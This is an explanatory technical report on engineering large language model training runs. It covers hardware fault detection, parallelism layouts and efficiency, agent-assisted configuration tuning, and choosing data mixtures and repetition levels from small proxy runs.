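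Altenbernd and colleagues tested a similar method on one GPU. Their detector looks for sudden changes in the size of the optimizer's update, and it slowed training by about 1%. Injected faults raised the final loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.26. However, the researchers switched the faults off during each repeat, so the second attempt was always correct, whereas a defective chip might produce the same error again.

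Another approach protects only the most vulnerable calculations. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in calculating attention's queries and keys during the forward pass caused lasting deviations, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues found that forward-pass errors were mostly short-lived. Protecting those calculations and monitoring the rest slowed models of about a billion parameters by 1.65% to 6.76%. On the hypothetical $250 million run, that would cost between $4 million and $17 million.

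### Tracing a hang or a slow chip

In a hang, nearly every chip is stuck waiting for others, though only one may be at fault. Standard communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before it times out. Diagnosing one hang manually took ByteDance's engineers more than an hour and a half.

Meta's tool collects records of which collective operations each GPU has joined and completed, and uses them to draw a graph of which operations are waiting for which. Suppose operation A cannot finish because one of its GPUs is still busy with operation B, and B is held up in the same way by operation C. If C is waiting for no other operation, the cause must lie in C. The tool then draws a second graph, of the GPUs within C, to find the GPU that the others are waiting for. The records show whether that GPU never joined the operation or joined and then made no progress. The analysis takes less than five seconds,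 even for 32,000 GPUs.

Meta's engineers tested the tool by injecting about 1,500 faults into dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 33 or so, it gave a short list of candidates that included the faulty server, usually because it could not distinguish a failed sender from a failed receiver. Every injected fault caused a hang, so the test does not measure how well the tool finds slow chips.

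A slow chip is hard to spot because it slows all the others equally. Meta finds it by adding up the time each chip spends in collective operations, including waiting. If most chips calculate for four seconds and one takes five, the others each spend an extra second in the collective operation waiting for it. The slow chip doesn't have to wait, so it has the shortest total.

ByteDance's system uses stack traces, which list the functions each program is currently running. It treats the machines in the largest group of identical traces as healthy and removes every machine in the part of the job that the outliers share. On 9,600 GPUs, this can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. In one case, the system removed six machines and training resumed. Stress tests later took several days to show that two of the six had defective processor cores, and waiting for that diagnosis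 would have left thousands of GPUs idle.

### The GPT-4.5 summation bug

Broken hardware and faulty code often produce the same symptom. In one month of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, code written by the training teams caused 5 of 26 hangs and 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses. Hardware or other infrastructure caused the rest.

OpenAI's engineers described an especially confusing case in a recorded discussion in April 2025, which Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises with quotations. While training GPT-4.5, they had several unsolved problems with apparently different symptoms, including crashes that were easy to dismiss because they came only once every hundred or thousand steps. When the team voted on the most likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used library for training models.

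OpenAI mostly used its own code for heavy calculations and used PyTorch for operations that had little effect on speed. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run used a path through the function that most users probably never reach. Fixing the bug made all the symptoms disappear.

An ordinary software bug can thus be almost invisible in small runs. If a bug affects each chip independently and causes one crash per 1,000 steps on 100,000 chips, it would cause about one per 1.6 million steps on 64 chips. Engineers on the small run would probably never see that crash, and would have little reason to investigate it if they did.

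InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers later made the opposite mistake in the company's data infrastructure. They treated two separate faults as one and could not find an explanation that fitted all the crashes. Collecting complete data on the crashes made the two patterns obvious. In both investigations, the engineers did not know how many faults they were looking for.

### What still depends on experienced people

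Software can now do much of the search for the fault once there is a clear symptom, such as a hang or a step that gives two different answers. People still have to decide whether an unclear symptom is worth pursuing. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, one speaker compared interpreting the noisy measurements to "reading tea leaves", and another estimated that about half of the signs that looked very bad turned out to be harmless.

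Diagnostic tools are also less reliable on new hardware. Wan and colleagues found that diagnostic software often lags behind new GPUs, so engineers depend more on general methods such as replaying the job. The software can cause faults itself. For example, one diagnostic program removed a setting that had held the GPUs at a fixed speed, and they slowed down during training.

Injecting faults on a small cluster is good practice for using these tools, but the faults are often too simple. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Altenbernd and colleagues also restricted the errors to matrix multiplication. When Ma and colleagues added checksums to matrix multiplications on their faulty servers, they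 could not reliably detect the errors, possibly because the defects were in other parts of the chips.

Engineers could get more realistic practice on machines with real defects. Ma and colleagues needed only one faulty server at a time, but it took a large cloud platform to find 15 of them. The platform later repaired those servers and returned them to use. A pause in frontier training would not end the supply of faulty servers, since cloud companies would still test servers between customers.

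Practice for a case like GPT-4.5 is harder to arrange. A colleague could plant a rare bug in the training code, but the engineers would start the exercise knowing there was a bug to find. On a real run, they would first have to decide whether a crash every thousand steps justified a search.

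## Splitting a model across tens of thousands of chips

A cluster with no faults can still waste most of its computing power if engineers divide the work badly. They must decide which part of the model each chip holds, which tokens it processes, and when it exchanges results with other chips. Each way of dividing the work is a kind of parallelism. Large runs combine several kinds, and the combination is called the run's layout.

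### What has to fit in memory

A chip needs memory for much more than the model's weights. Most large runs use mixed precision: the chips calculate with 16-bit or smaller numbers but keep a 32-bit copy of every parameter, because rounding would otherwise wipe out small updates. With Adam as the optimizer, each parameter takes up

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 8 (Adam's two averages) = 16 bytes

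A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, therefore needs 25.6 terabytes, which would completely fill 320 chips with 80 GB each.

Those chips would have no room for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs again. Activations can take up more memory than everything else combined. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that training Mixtral 8×22B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 32 GPUs would require each GPU to hold 198 GB of activations and 79 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state. Engineers can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. By the 6ND rule, repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the computation.

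### Dividing the data

Data parallelism is the basic arrangement described earlier, in which several copies of the model share the batch. The copies exchange gradients only once per step, and can do much of this while the backward pass is still running. However, every copy stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. To avoid this, N copies can divide the stored state among themselves, which engineers call sharding:

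- Sharding the 32-bit parameters and Adam's averages leaves 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter on each copy.
- Sharding the gradients as well leaves 2 + 14/N.
- Sharding the weights too leaves 16/N.

*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes this as using more communication to save memory. Once the weights are sharded, the chips must collect each layer's weights before using them, in both the forward and backward passes. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this moves 1.5 times as much data as exchanging gradients alone. The chips must repeat this for every micro-batch, the portion of the batch that they process at one time.

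Chips can fetch weights early, because the weights don't depend on the calculation in progress. Fetching too late makes the chips wait, and fetching too early takes up memory. Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA tested three refinements to this timing on 256 GPUs, using a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing all three cut training speed by 20%.

### Dividing the model

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips. Two chips might each hold half of a matrix and compute half of a layer's output, then combine their results. They have to combine results in every layer, and the next calculation usually can't start until they finish. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a small group of chips with very fast links. Splitting a matrix among more chips also leaves each with a smaller multiplication, which uses the chip less efficiently.

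Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive set of layers, called a stage. A stage passes its activations to the next one, so it communicates little, but the later stages have nothing to do at first and the earlier ones run out of work at the end. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage takes one unit of time per micro-batch. The last stage starts after p − 1 units and works for m more. Every stage is therefore busy for m units out of m + p − 1, and the idle share is

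(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With p = 4 stages and m = 16 micro-batches, chips are idle 16% of the time. Giving each chip v smaller pieces of the model instead of one large piece reduces the idle share to (p − 1)/(vm + p − 1), but requires more transfers between stages. With v = 4, the idle share is 4.5%.

Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA measured a pipeline with exactly these settings and found that the first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting. The formula assumes that all stages take equally long, but here the last stage's computation took 20% longer than average. It had only 7 of the 30 layers, but it was probably slower because it also had to compute the model's output. A pipeline also needs a lot of memory, since the first stage has to keep the activations of several micro-batches until their backward passes return.

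Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results travel back. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this traffic can be hidden behind computation if the transfer takes no longer than the computation. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sending one token to one expert and back takes 3h bytes, and the expert performs 6hd operations, where h is the model's width and d, the expert's width, is 3,072. That is 2d, or 6,144, operations per byte, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need to exchange 163 GB a second to hide the traffic.

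The GPUs in NVIDIA's test can exchange 900 GB a second within a group of 72, but only 100 GB a second with GPUs outside it. Expert traffic therefore has to stay inside a group, and Fan and colleagues kept it there. DeepSeek's software also divides the experts into waves. While a chip computes one wave, it receives tokens for the next and sends back results from the previous one.

Expert parallelism works poorly if some experts get far more tokens than others, because chips with less work have to wait for the busiest one. In a trained DeepSeek-V3 model with its experts spread over 32 chips, Raina and colleagues found that the busiest chip in a typical layer had 2.1 times the average load. Different chips were busiest in different layers, though, so the imbalance over a whole step was only 5% to 12%.

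### Dividing a long sequence

Context parallelism splits a single sequence across chips. Most of a model's calculations treat each token separately, so splitting the sequence does not affect them. Attention is the exception because, for each token, it uses the keys and values of earlier tokens, which may be on other chips.

Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 2-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs with increasingly long sequences, keeping the number of tokens per step the same. Each GPU could hold a whole 8,000-token sequence, but 128 GPUs had to share a million-token one. At that length, useful computation per second was 30% lower. A step took 35.8 seconds instead of 5.1, mostly because attention takes more work on long sequences, but also because the GPUs could do almost no computation while they exchanged attention data, since the sequence now extended over two groups with a slower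 network between them.

### A layout for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. One possible layout, not DeepSeek's own, puts each copy of the model on 1,024 chips, split into 16 pipeline stages of 64 chips. Because 61 is prime, the stages can't be equal, so thirteen have four layers and three have three. Each chip holds 6 of the 384 experts in every layer of its stage. If the 64 chips also shard the remaining weights, each chip needs 25 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, which leaves 55 GB for activations and temporary data.

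The number of copies depends on the batch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch, 94.4 million tokens, contains about 23,040 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If each of the 64 chips in a stage works on one sequence at a time, a micro-batch has 64 sequences, and the batch contains 360 micro-batches for the copies to share:

| Copies | Chips | Micro-batches per copy | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 180 | 8% |
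| 8 | 8,192 | 45 | 25% |
| 24 | 24,576 | 15 | 50% |
| 90 | 92,160 | 4 | 79% |

Going from 24 copies of the model to 90 uses almost four times as many chips but does only 1.6 times as much work. The layout that suits 2,048 chips is inefficient on 92,160, even with the same model and batch.

Engineers could raise the batch size, but this helps only up to what Foreman calls the critical batch size. Below that size, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps, but above it, larger batches save few steps and training becomes less stable. Foreman reports that large jobs at Argonne National Laboratory exceed the critical batch size when they use about 2,000 machines.

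Another option is to shard the weights instead of using a pipeline. Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA did this with a shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 256 to 1,024 GPUs. Training was 27% to 31% faster than with a pipeline but used 29% to 48% more memory. The speed advantage shrank with larger batches, which gave the pipeline more micro-batches.

They also trained the full 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs without a pipeline. The batch had about 100 million tokens, close to DeepSeek's, and each GPU processed one sequence. Each GPU was 9% faster when the same batch ran on half as many GPUs. To use more than 12,288 GPUs without a larger batch, the team would have had to split sequences or add pipeline stages. The limit is tighter for the hypothetical 100,000-chip run described earlier, because its batch of 30 million tokens has only 300 tokens per chip.

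### How much of the computing power a run uses

Engineers usually judge a layout by its model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into necessary calculations:

MFU = 6N × tokens per second / (K × peak operations per second of one chip)

N is the number of parameters used per token, and K is the number of chips. Recomputed activations don't count as useful work. If the hypothetical run's chips have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, their sustained speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ is an MFU of 40%. At an MFU of 30%, the run would take 69 days instead of 52 and cost $83 million more.

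Many published figures are lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, or 18% counting the slow steps after restarts. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project, measured eight models on 8 to 128 GPUs and found MFU between 3% and 36% before the settings were tuned. The lowest figures came from mixture-of-experts models, which do relatively little computation for the data they exchange. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites a case in which communication took 32% of the training time.

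NVIDIA's run on 12,288 GPUs reached 1,060 trillion operations per second per GPU. That is roughly 47% of the 16-bit peak, the measure the Beam team used. But the run did much of its work with 8-bit numbers, which these chips can process about twice as fast, and it reached nearer 24% of the 8-bit peak. An MFU figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which peak it uses. Raw speeds vary even more. *Piper* (2026) reports 33 trillion operations per second per GPU for a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, about a thirtieth of NVIDIA's figure, though on different hardware. Efficiency at that scale was 73% of its level at 64 GPUs.

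### How the network shapes the layout

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs is too large for one building. In Meta's, the delay between GPUs grows steeply with distance, as Salpekar and colleagues report:

| Location of the two GPUs | Delay relative to the same rack |
|---|---|
| Different racks in one zone of a building | 7 times |
| Different zones of a building | 15 times |
| Different buildings | 30 times |

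The connections between zones and between buildings would also need 2.8 times their current capacity for every GPU to send data across them at full speed.

Meta keeps tensor parallelism on the fastest links, because the chips can do little else while they wait. Expert and pipeline traffic can travel farther because it can partly overlap with computation. Each replica of the model stays within one zone or building, and only data-parallel traffic between replicas crosses between buildings. This arrangement also allows one replica to restart while the others continue.

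Meta's engineers extended tensor parallelism across two servers, although the network between them was about eight times slower than the links inside each server. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* describes how each GPU first exchanges data with its neighbours in the same server and starts calculating. The first piece of data from the other server has arrived by the time the GPU finishes with its neighbours' data.

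Long distances also require different communication software. To keep a connection busy, a sender must have enough data in transit to fill the delay before a reply comes back. At the same bandwidth, 30 times the delay requires 30 times as much data in transit. NVIDIA's standard software copied messages into temporary buffers and sent them in pieces that were too small for Meta's longer connections. The copying also used parts of the GPU that could have been computing. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) addresses this competition for the GPU with software from a Chinese group that raised training speed by up to 5.3%.

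Meta switched to direct transfers, which send a whole message into the network at once. Direct transfers alone performed poorly because too much data piled up in the switches. The engineers then went back to dividing messages into segments and limited how many could be in transit at once, with a separate limit for each of four distances. The new software made Llama 4's training steps up to 12% faster. The engineers could not have tuned those limits on a single server, because the data there never enters the network.

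### New designs that force a new layout

A layout also depends on details of the model and the optimizer. Adam updates each parameter separately, so engineers can split its state across chips at any point. Muon needs a matrix's whole gradient for each update, but ordinary sharding splits that gradient across many chips. Muon also does much more arithmetic than Adam. In Foreman's test of a 2-billion-parameter model on two machines, training with Muon processed 37% fewer tokens per second than training with a version of Adam.

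DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this by assigning whole matrices to chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 70,000 expert matrices, so every chip can get a nearly equal share of them. The other matrices are fewer and vary in size, and the engineers used a packing algorithm to spread them over a limited number of chips, with at most five on each. They padded the smaller loads with empty space to make them equal, which usually takes less than 10% extra memory. When there are more copies of the model than this arrangement can use, the extra copies repeat the Muon calculation, because that takes less memory than dividing it further.

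DeepSeek also sends the experts' gradients as 16-bit numbers to halve the traffic. The chips exchange all the gradients and then add them locally in 32 bits, because an ordinary collective operation would add them in stages and round at every stage.

Attention caused a different problem, because context parallelism can split groups of tokens that need to be compressed together. To handle long texts efficiently, DeepSeek-V4 compresses the keys and values of several consecutive tokens into one entry, using groups of 4 tokens in some layers and 128 in others. If each chip holds 1,024 tokens and a document begins at token 3, the groups of four are 3–6, 7–10 and so on, up to 1,023–1,026, which is split evenly between two chips. The number of compressed entries also varies between chips, whereas collective operations work best when each chip has the same amount of data.

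DeepSeek solved this in two steps. Each chip first sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next chip, enough to complete any group at the boundary. Every chip then compresses its entries, pads the result to a fixed length and shares it with the others. The software removes the padding between the useful entries. The Motif team also had to adapt context parallelism to its model, in which three of every four attention layers attend only to nearby tokens (*Motif 3*).

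DeepSeek-V4 also passes four parallel streams of data from layer to layer instead of one, so its pipeline stages have more data to send. Even after the engineers rewrote the relevant programs, recomputed some activations and adjusted the pipeline schedule, the extra streams made a pipeline stage take 6.7% longer.

The number format can affect how a matrix is split across chips. The 8-bit format in NVIDIA's tests requires each chip's part of a matrix to have a multiple of 32 rows. One of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's matrices has only 512 rows, or 8 for each of 64 chips, and padding each part to 32 rows would make the matrix four times as large. Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore kept a full copy on every chip. Engineers may have to make adjustments like this again for the next generation of chips.

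### Letting software choose the layout

There are too many possible layouts to try them all. For Mixtral 8×22B on only 64 GPUs, Raina and colleagues count roughly 160 ways to divide the GPUs among the kinds of parallelism. Other settings bring the total to about 10,000 combinations, and only a few of these both fit in memory and run fast.

AI agents can now do much of this search. *ASAP* (2025) describes a group of agents that diagnose an inefficient layout and propose a better one. Amazon's ATTUNE also runs the experiments. A coding agent starts from a working configuration, looks for what is slowing it down, changes one setting (or a few that depend on each other) and measures the result. On three models that Amazon trains for its advertising business, training with ATTUNE's configurations was on average 1.7 times as fast as with those of the company's own experts. The team developed ATTUNE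 on these same models, so the speedup may be smaller on others.

On four models that were not used to develop ATTUNE, the gains depended heavily on the starting configuration. One public configuration came from a different kind of job on twice as many GPUs, and the agent made it 2.6 times as fast. Vendors had already tuned two others for the same hardware, and the agent made one of them 7% faster and did not improve the other.

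The agent's best result on another model, GLM-4.5, was a 55% increase in training speed. It turned off tensor parallelism, which made the job run out of memory. The agent worked out that activations were the cause and turned on recomputation, which it expected to add little time because the GPUs were idle much of the time anyway. Two other searches on the same model didn't try this and gained 22% and 25%.

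Fan and colleagues at Amazon checked the lessons ATTUNE had recorded against the original measurements. About a fifth were wrong, and several applied only to the job they came from. People now review each lesson before ATTUNE can use it in later searches.

A faster configuration can also change what the model learns. For instance, one setting saves time by dropping tokens when an expert receives too many. Separate software checks every configuration the agent proposes. In tests, it approved all 460 legitimate runs and caught all 34 faults that came from settings or affected the forward pass. It missed all nine faults that affected only the later part of a training step or changed the starting loss too little. In one of these, copies of the model skipped an exchange of gradients. The agent doesn't edit code, so it is unlikely to cause these faults, but an engineer who rewrites the communication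 software could.

### How well predictions replace trials

Raina and colleagues at AMD avoid most trials by predicting a layout's speed from measurements on eight GPUs or fewer. Their software shrinks the job until it fits, times one layer of each type, and calculates what the full job would add. It can simulate a pipeline almost exactly from the time each layer takes, and it estimates network traffic from message sizes and link speeds.

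The predictions were within about 10% of measured speed in the main tests. For DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs, the error was 4.7%. Calculon, an older performance model that uses only hardware specifications, was off by 29% on average in a comparison on 64 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025), another performance model, was off by 0.4% on 128 GPUs and 2.4% on 1,024.

To choose a layout, engineers mainly need to rank the options correctly by speed. In each of three sets of seven to nine configurations, AMD's software picked the one that turned out fastest. An agent using its predictions took less than half an hour on one server to find a configuration for Mixtral that ran 27% faster on 32 GPUs than AMD's published one. Part of that gain must come from using 8-bit numbers where the published configuration used 16-bit ones.

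None of these tests went beyond 1,024 GPUs. AMD's software doesn't model congestion, which mattered little there because the heaviest traffic stayed inside servers. On Meta's cluster, congestion determined whether direct transfers were an improvement.

NVIDIA's results also suggest caution about extrapolating, because tests on 256 GPUs alone would have underestimated how much one improvement helped on 1,024 and overestimated another. Fan and colleagues' method was 1.25 times as fast as an older form of sharding on 256 GPUs and 1.55 times as fast on 1,024. The older method lost time because GPUs increasingly had to wait for the last one to join each exchange, and the delay varied widely from step to step. By contrast, the team's improved way of running Muon was 1.55 times as fast as a simpler version on 256 GPUs but only 1.15 times as fast on 1,024, where more copies shared the work.

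Trials on the full cluster are cheap compared with the run itself. ATTUNE's searches for GLM-4.5 took an average of about five hours on 128 GPUs. Five hours on the hypothetical 100,000 chips would cost about $1 million, while a layout only 1% faster would save $2.5 million. Each trial is short enough to fit under the cap of 10²⁴ operations per run in the earlier example, but a limit of 10,000 chips would rule out full-cluster trials. Engineers could still split 10,000 chips between two distant buildings to practise coping with the delay, but they could not reproduce the congestion that 100,000 chips cause.

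## Choosing the data mixture for a run that happens once

The data mixture is the share of the training data that comes from each source, such as web pages, code or mathematics. Engineers settle most of it before the run starts, with no second large run for comparison. A poor mixture is harder to correct than an inefficient layout, which engineers can replace at the next restart without losing anything the model has learned. By the time anyone notices a poor mixture, the model may have trained on trillions of tokens drawn from it.

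### What the team has to decide

The team behind *K2-Horizon* compared three mixtures made from the same sources:

| Source | Web-heavy | Maths-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| Source code | 13.4% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Code reasoning, mostly synthetic | 11.6% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Instructions with answers | 4.1% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
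| Synthetic texts that show planning and other behaviours | 16.4% | 12.5% | 19.0% |
| Other languages | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The choice is difficult because the most useful text is also the scarcest. Instructions and worked mathematics improve a model quickly, but there isn't much of either. The team expected their benefit to level off early and web text to become more useful as models grow.

A stricter filter improves a data source but also shrinks it, so the run uses it up sooner. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun loosened its code filter to keep more variety. It had been rejecting any document that broke a quality rule, and it began accepting documents with up to six violations.

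### Computing the shares from small runs

DoReMi, a method that researchers at Google and Stanford published in 2023, adjusts the shares while a small model trains. The engineers first train a small reference model on a default mixture. They then train a second small model and give more weight to the sources on which it still does worse than the reference. If w_i is the weight of source i, and ℓ_i and ℓ_i^ref are the two models' losses on it, the update is

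w_i ← w_i × exp(η × max(ℓ_i − ℓ_i^ref, 0))

The method then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two sources have equal weight, the second model's loss is higher than the reference model's by 0.3 on one and 0.1 on the other, and η is 1. The shares become 55% and 45%. Some text is hard to predict only because it is noisy, and more training on it would not help, so the method subtracts the reference loss. The large run uses the weights averaged over the whole small run.

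RegMix trains hundreds of tiny models, each on a different random mixture, and fits a regression that predicts the loss from the shares. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this is an old kind of experiment in statistics, in which the ingredients of a recipe must add up to a whole. A standard regression for such experiments is

loss = Σ b_i r_i + Σ b_ij r_i r_j

where r_i is the share of source i and the second sum runs over pairs of sources. Without the second sum, the formula would always recommend giving everything to one source. With two sources, b₁ = 3.0, b₂ = 3.2 and b₁₂ = −1.0, the first source alone gives a loss of 3.0, but a 60/40 mixture gives 2.84.

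Mixing laws assume a particular curve instead. One common form for the loss on text of type i is

L_i = c_i + k_i exp(−Σ t_ij r_j)

where t_ij measures how much source j helps with text of type i. If only mathematical text helps with mathematics, and c = 1.0, k = 1.5 and t = 5, the first 10% of mathematics in the mixture lowers the loss by 0.59, the next 10% by 0.36 and the next by 0.22. To predict a large run, engineers also need the number of parameters N and of training tokens D, for example

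L = E(r) + A(r)/N^α + B(r)/D^β

Here r stands for the whole mixture, and E, A and B may all depend on it.

These methods normally produce one fixed mixture. In *RegMix-D* (2026), Zhao, Miao and colleagues fitted the regression to the losses throughout each small run, which let them predict the best mixture for each stage of a longer run. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens did better across 13 tasks with this schedule than with the mixtures from RegMix or DoReMi. RegMix-D still beat RegMix when it used only 128 small models, which took a quarter of RegMix's usual computation.

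### How often small runs pick the right data

A team that trains only on the mixture it chose never learns how the others would have done. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained every option to the end, at a scale small enough to make this practical. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter.

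The researchers compared 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the dataset that won in a small model also won at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten benchmarks. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the computation of the larger one. In most of the roughly 60 pairs where the small-model result was wrong, the two datasets probably had close scores, so many of the mistakes would have made little difference.

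Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, and none chose between datasets better than a test at a single size that used the same computation. Fitting several sizes should help when one dataset starts behind another and later overtakes it, which a single-size test cannot predict. Overtaking seemed frequent, but it was hard to distinguish from noise, because the scores of runs that differed only in their random seed could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

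The hit rate also depends on what engineers measure. Small models fail almost every programming problem, so engineers learn little about the data from the number solved. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, decisions on two programming benchmarks went from near chance to about 80% correct. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) likewise warns that tiny models have not trained enough to be accurate guides for mathematics and code, both of which labs care about a great deal.

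The hypothetical frontier run described earlier uses about 250,000 times as much computation as one of the largest models in this study. Repeating the experiment at that scale would take 25 runs at $250 million each, or $6.25 billion, before any repeats with new seeds.

### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Small runs can also mislead for reasons other than model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one reasonable learning rate, and the other version gave better results at a slightly higher rate that was also reasonable.

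A single training step shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation text, H the curvature of the validation loss and η the learning rate, then the validation loss changes by about

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term rewards data that push the model in a useful direction, and the second penalises overshooting. Suppose dataset A has values of 1.0 for g_val · g and 30 for gᵀHg, and dataset B has 0.8 and 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0085 and B by 0.0075. At 0.03, A lowers it by 0.0165 and B by 0.0195, so B now looks better.

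This is awkward for large companies, where one team typically chooses the data and another then tunes the learning rate for that data. Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. They ranked 23 datasets using the 125-million-parameter model and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small model was trained at a standard rate, but their rank correlation was above 0.95 when its rate was 30 times lower.

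The remedy takes little compute, but a model that trains this slowly barely memorises anything, so it presumably cannot show what happens when a large run repeats the same text many times.

### Why the best mixture depends on scale

All these methods rely on what *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* calls rank preservation, the assumption that mixtures that do relatively well in a small model will also do so in a large one. The formula for L shows when this fails. Suppose mixture A gives a loss of 1.80 + 2.0/D^0.3 and mixture B gives 1.90 + 1.5/D^0.3, with D in billions of tokens. At 10 billion tokens, B has the lower loss, 2.65 against 2.80. At a trillion, A does, 2.05 against 2.09. The curves cross at about 214 billion tokens, so a team that tested only below that point would choose the wrong mixture for a trillion-token run.

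The K2-Horizon team faced a choice of this kind. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks and the web-heavy one 36.6. The instruction-heavy mixture also led at every checkpoint that the team tested. The team then predicted the scores of larger models in two steps:

1. It trained 33 small models on each mixture, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 59 billion tokens, and fitted curves that predict the loss on several kinds of text.
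2. It used earlier experiments, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, to work out how those losses translate into benchmark scores.

For a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the predicted order was reversed: 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture, 56.7 for the maths-heavy one and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. The team chose the web-heavy mixture. The prediction was for a model about 20 times the size of the largest in the first step, and for 340 times the largest number of tokens used there. The finished models did well, but that doesn't show the instruction-heavy mixture would have done worse.

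Scarce data give a simpler reason for the best mixture to change. If a source has n tokens and makes up a share h of a run with T tokens, the run goes through it

hT / n

times. A source of 100 billion tokens with a 20% share supplies 200 billion tokens to a 1-trillion-token run, which means two passes. In a run of 33 trillion tokens, the length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, the same share means 66 passes. To stay at four, engineers would have to cut the share to 1.2%.

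Repetition probably doesn't explain the reversal that the K2-Horizon team predicted. The team had roughly 750 billion tokens of instruction data, so a 20-trillion-token run on the instruction-heavy mixture would have gone through that data about 3.5 times. The small runs used at most about 1% of it, so the fitted curves could not include any effect of repetition.

### How much repetition a model tolerates

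*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) is the standard work on repeated data. Later researchers usually take from it that about four passes are nearly as good as new text and that further passes help less and less. One common approximation values U distinct tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, at

U + 15U (1 − e^(−R/15))

new tokens. By this formula, 66 passes through 100 billion tokens are worth about 1.6 trillion new tokens, though the run spends 6.6 trillion on them.

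The formula underestimates the harm from extreme repetition because the loss it predicts never rises with another pass over the data. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), models with 134 and 336 million parameters trained on only 7.4 million tokens. Their loss on new text was lowest after about five passes and had risen by more than 2.7 by the 32nd. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that 59 passes were best for models with 146 million parameters and 100 million distinct tokens. These models were about the same size as the smaller model in the 2026 paper but had over 13 times as much distinct text. The experiments also used different training settings, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference.

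Benchmark scores in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) suggest a limit on repetition closer to the usual rule. With a well-filtered web dataset, the average score on one set of tasks fell from 55.0 after one pass to 53.2 after five and 49.0 after ten. A version with more duplicates removed scored 1.7 points lower after one pass but 0.5 higher after ten. This is another case of repetition reversing the ranking of two datasets, though the original stayed ahead on a second benchmark.

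### Imitating repetition by shrinking the source

A small run can repeat a source as many times as a large one if engineers shrink the source by the same factor as the run. The 20-billion-token proxy run described earlier is 1,650 times smaller than the 33-trillion-token run, so they would cut the source from 100 billion tokens to 61 million. A 20% share would then mean 66 passes, as in the full run.

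MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, chose its data this way. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports that low-quality text became much less useful after the model had trained on it twice, while high-quality text stayed useful for up to four passes.

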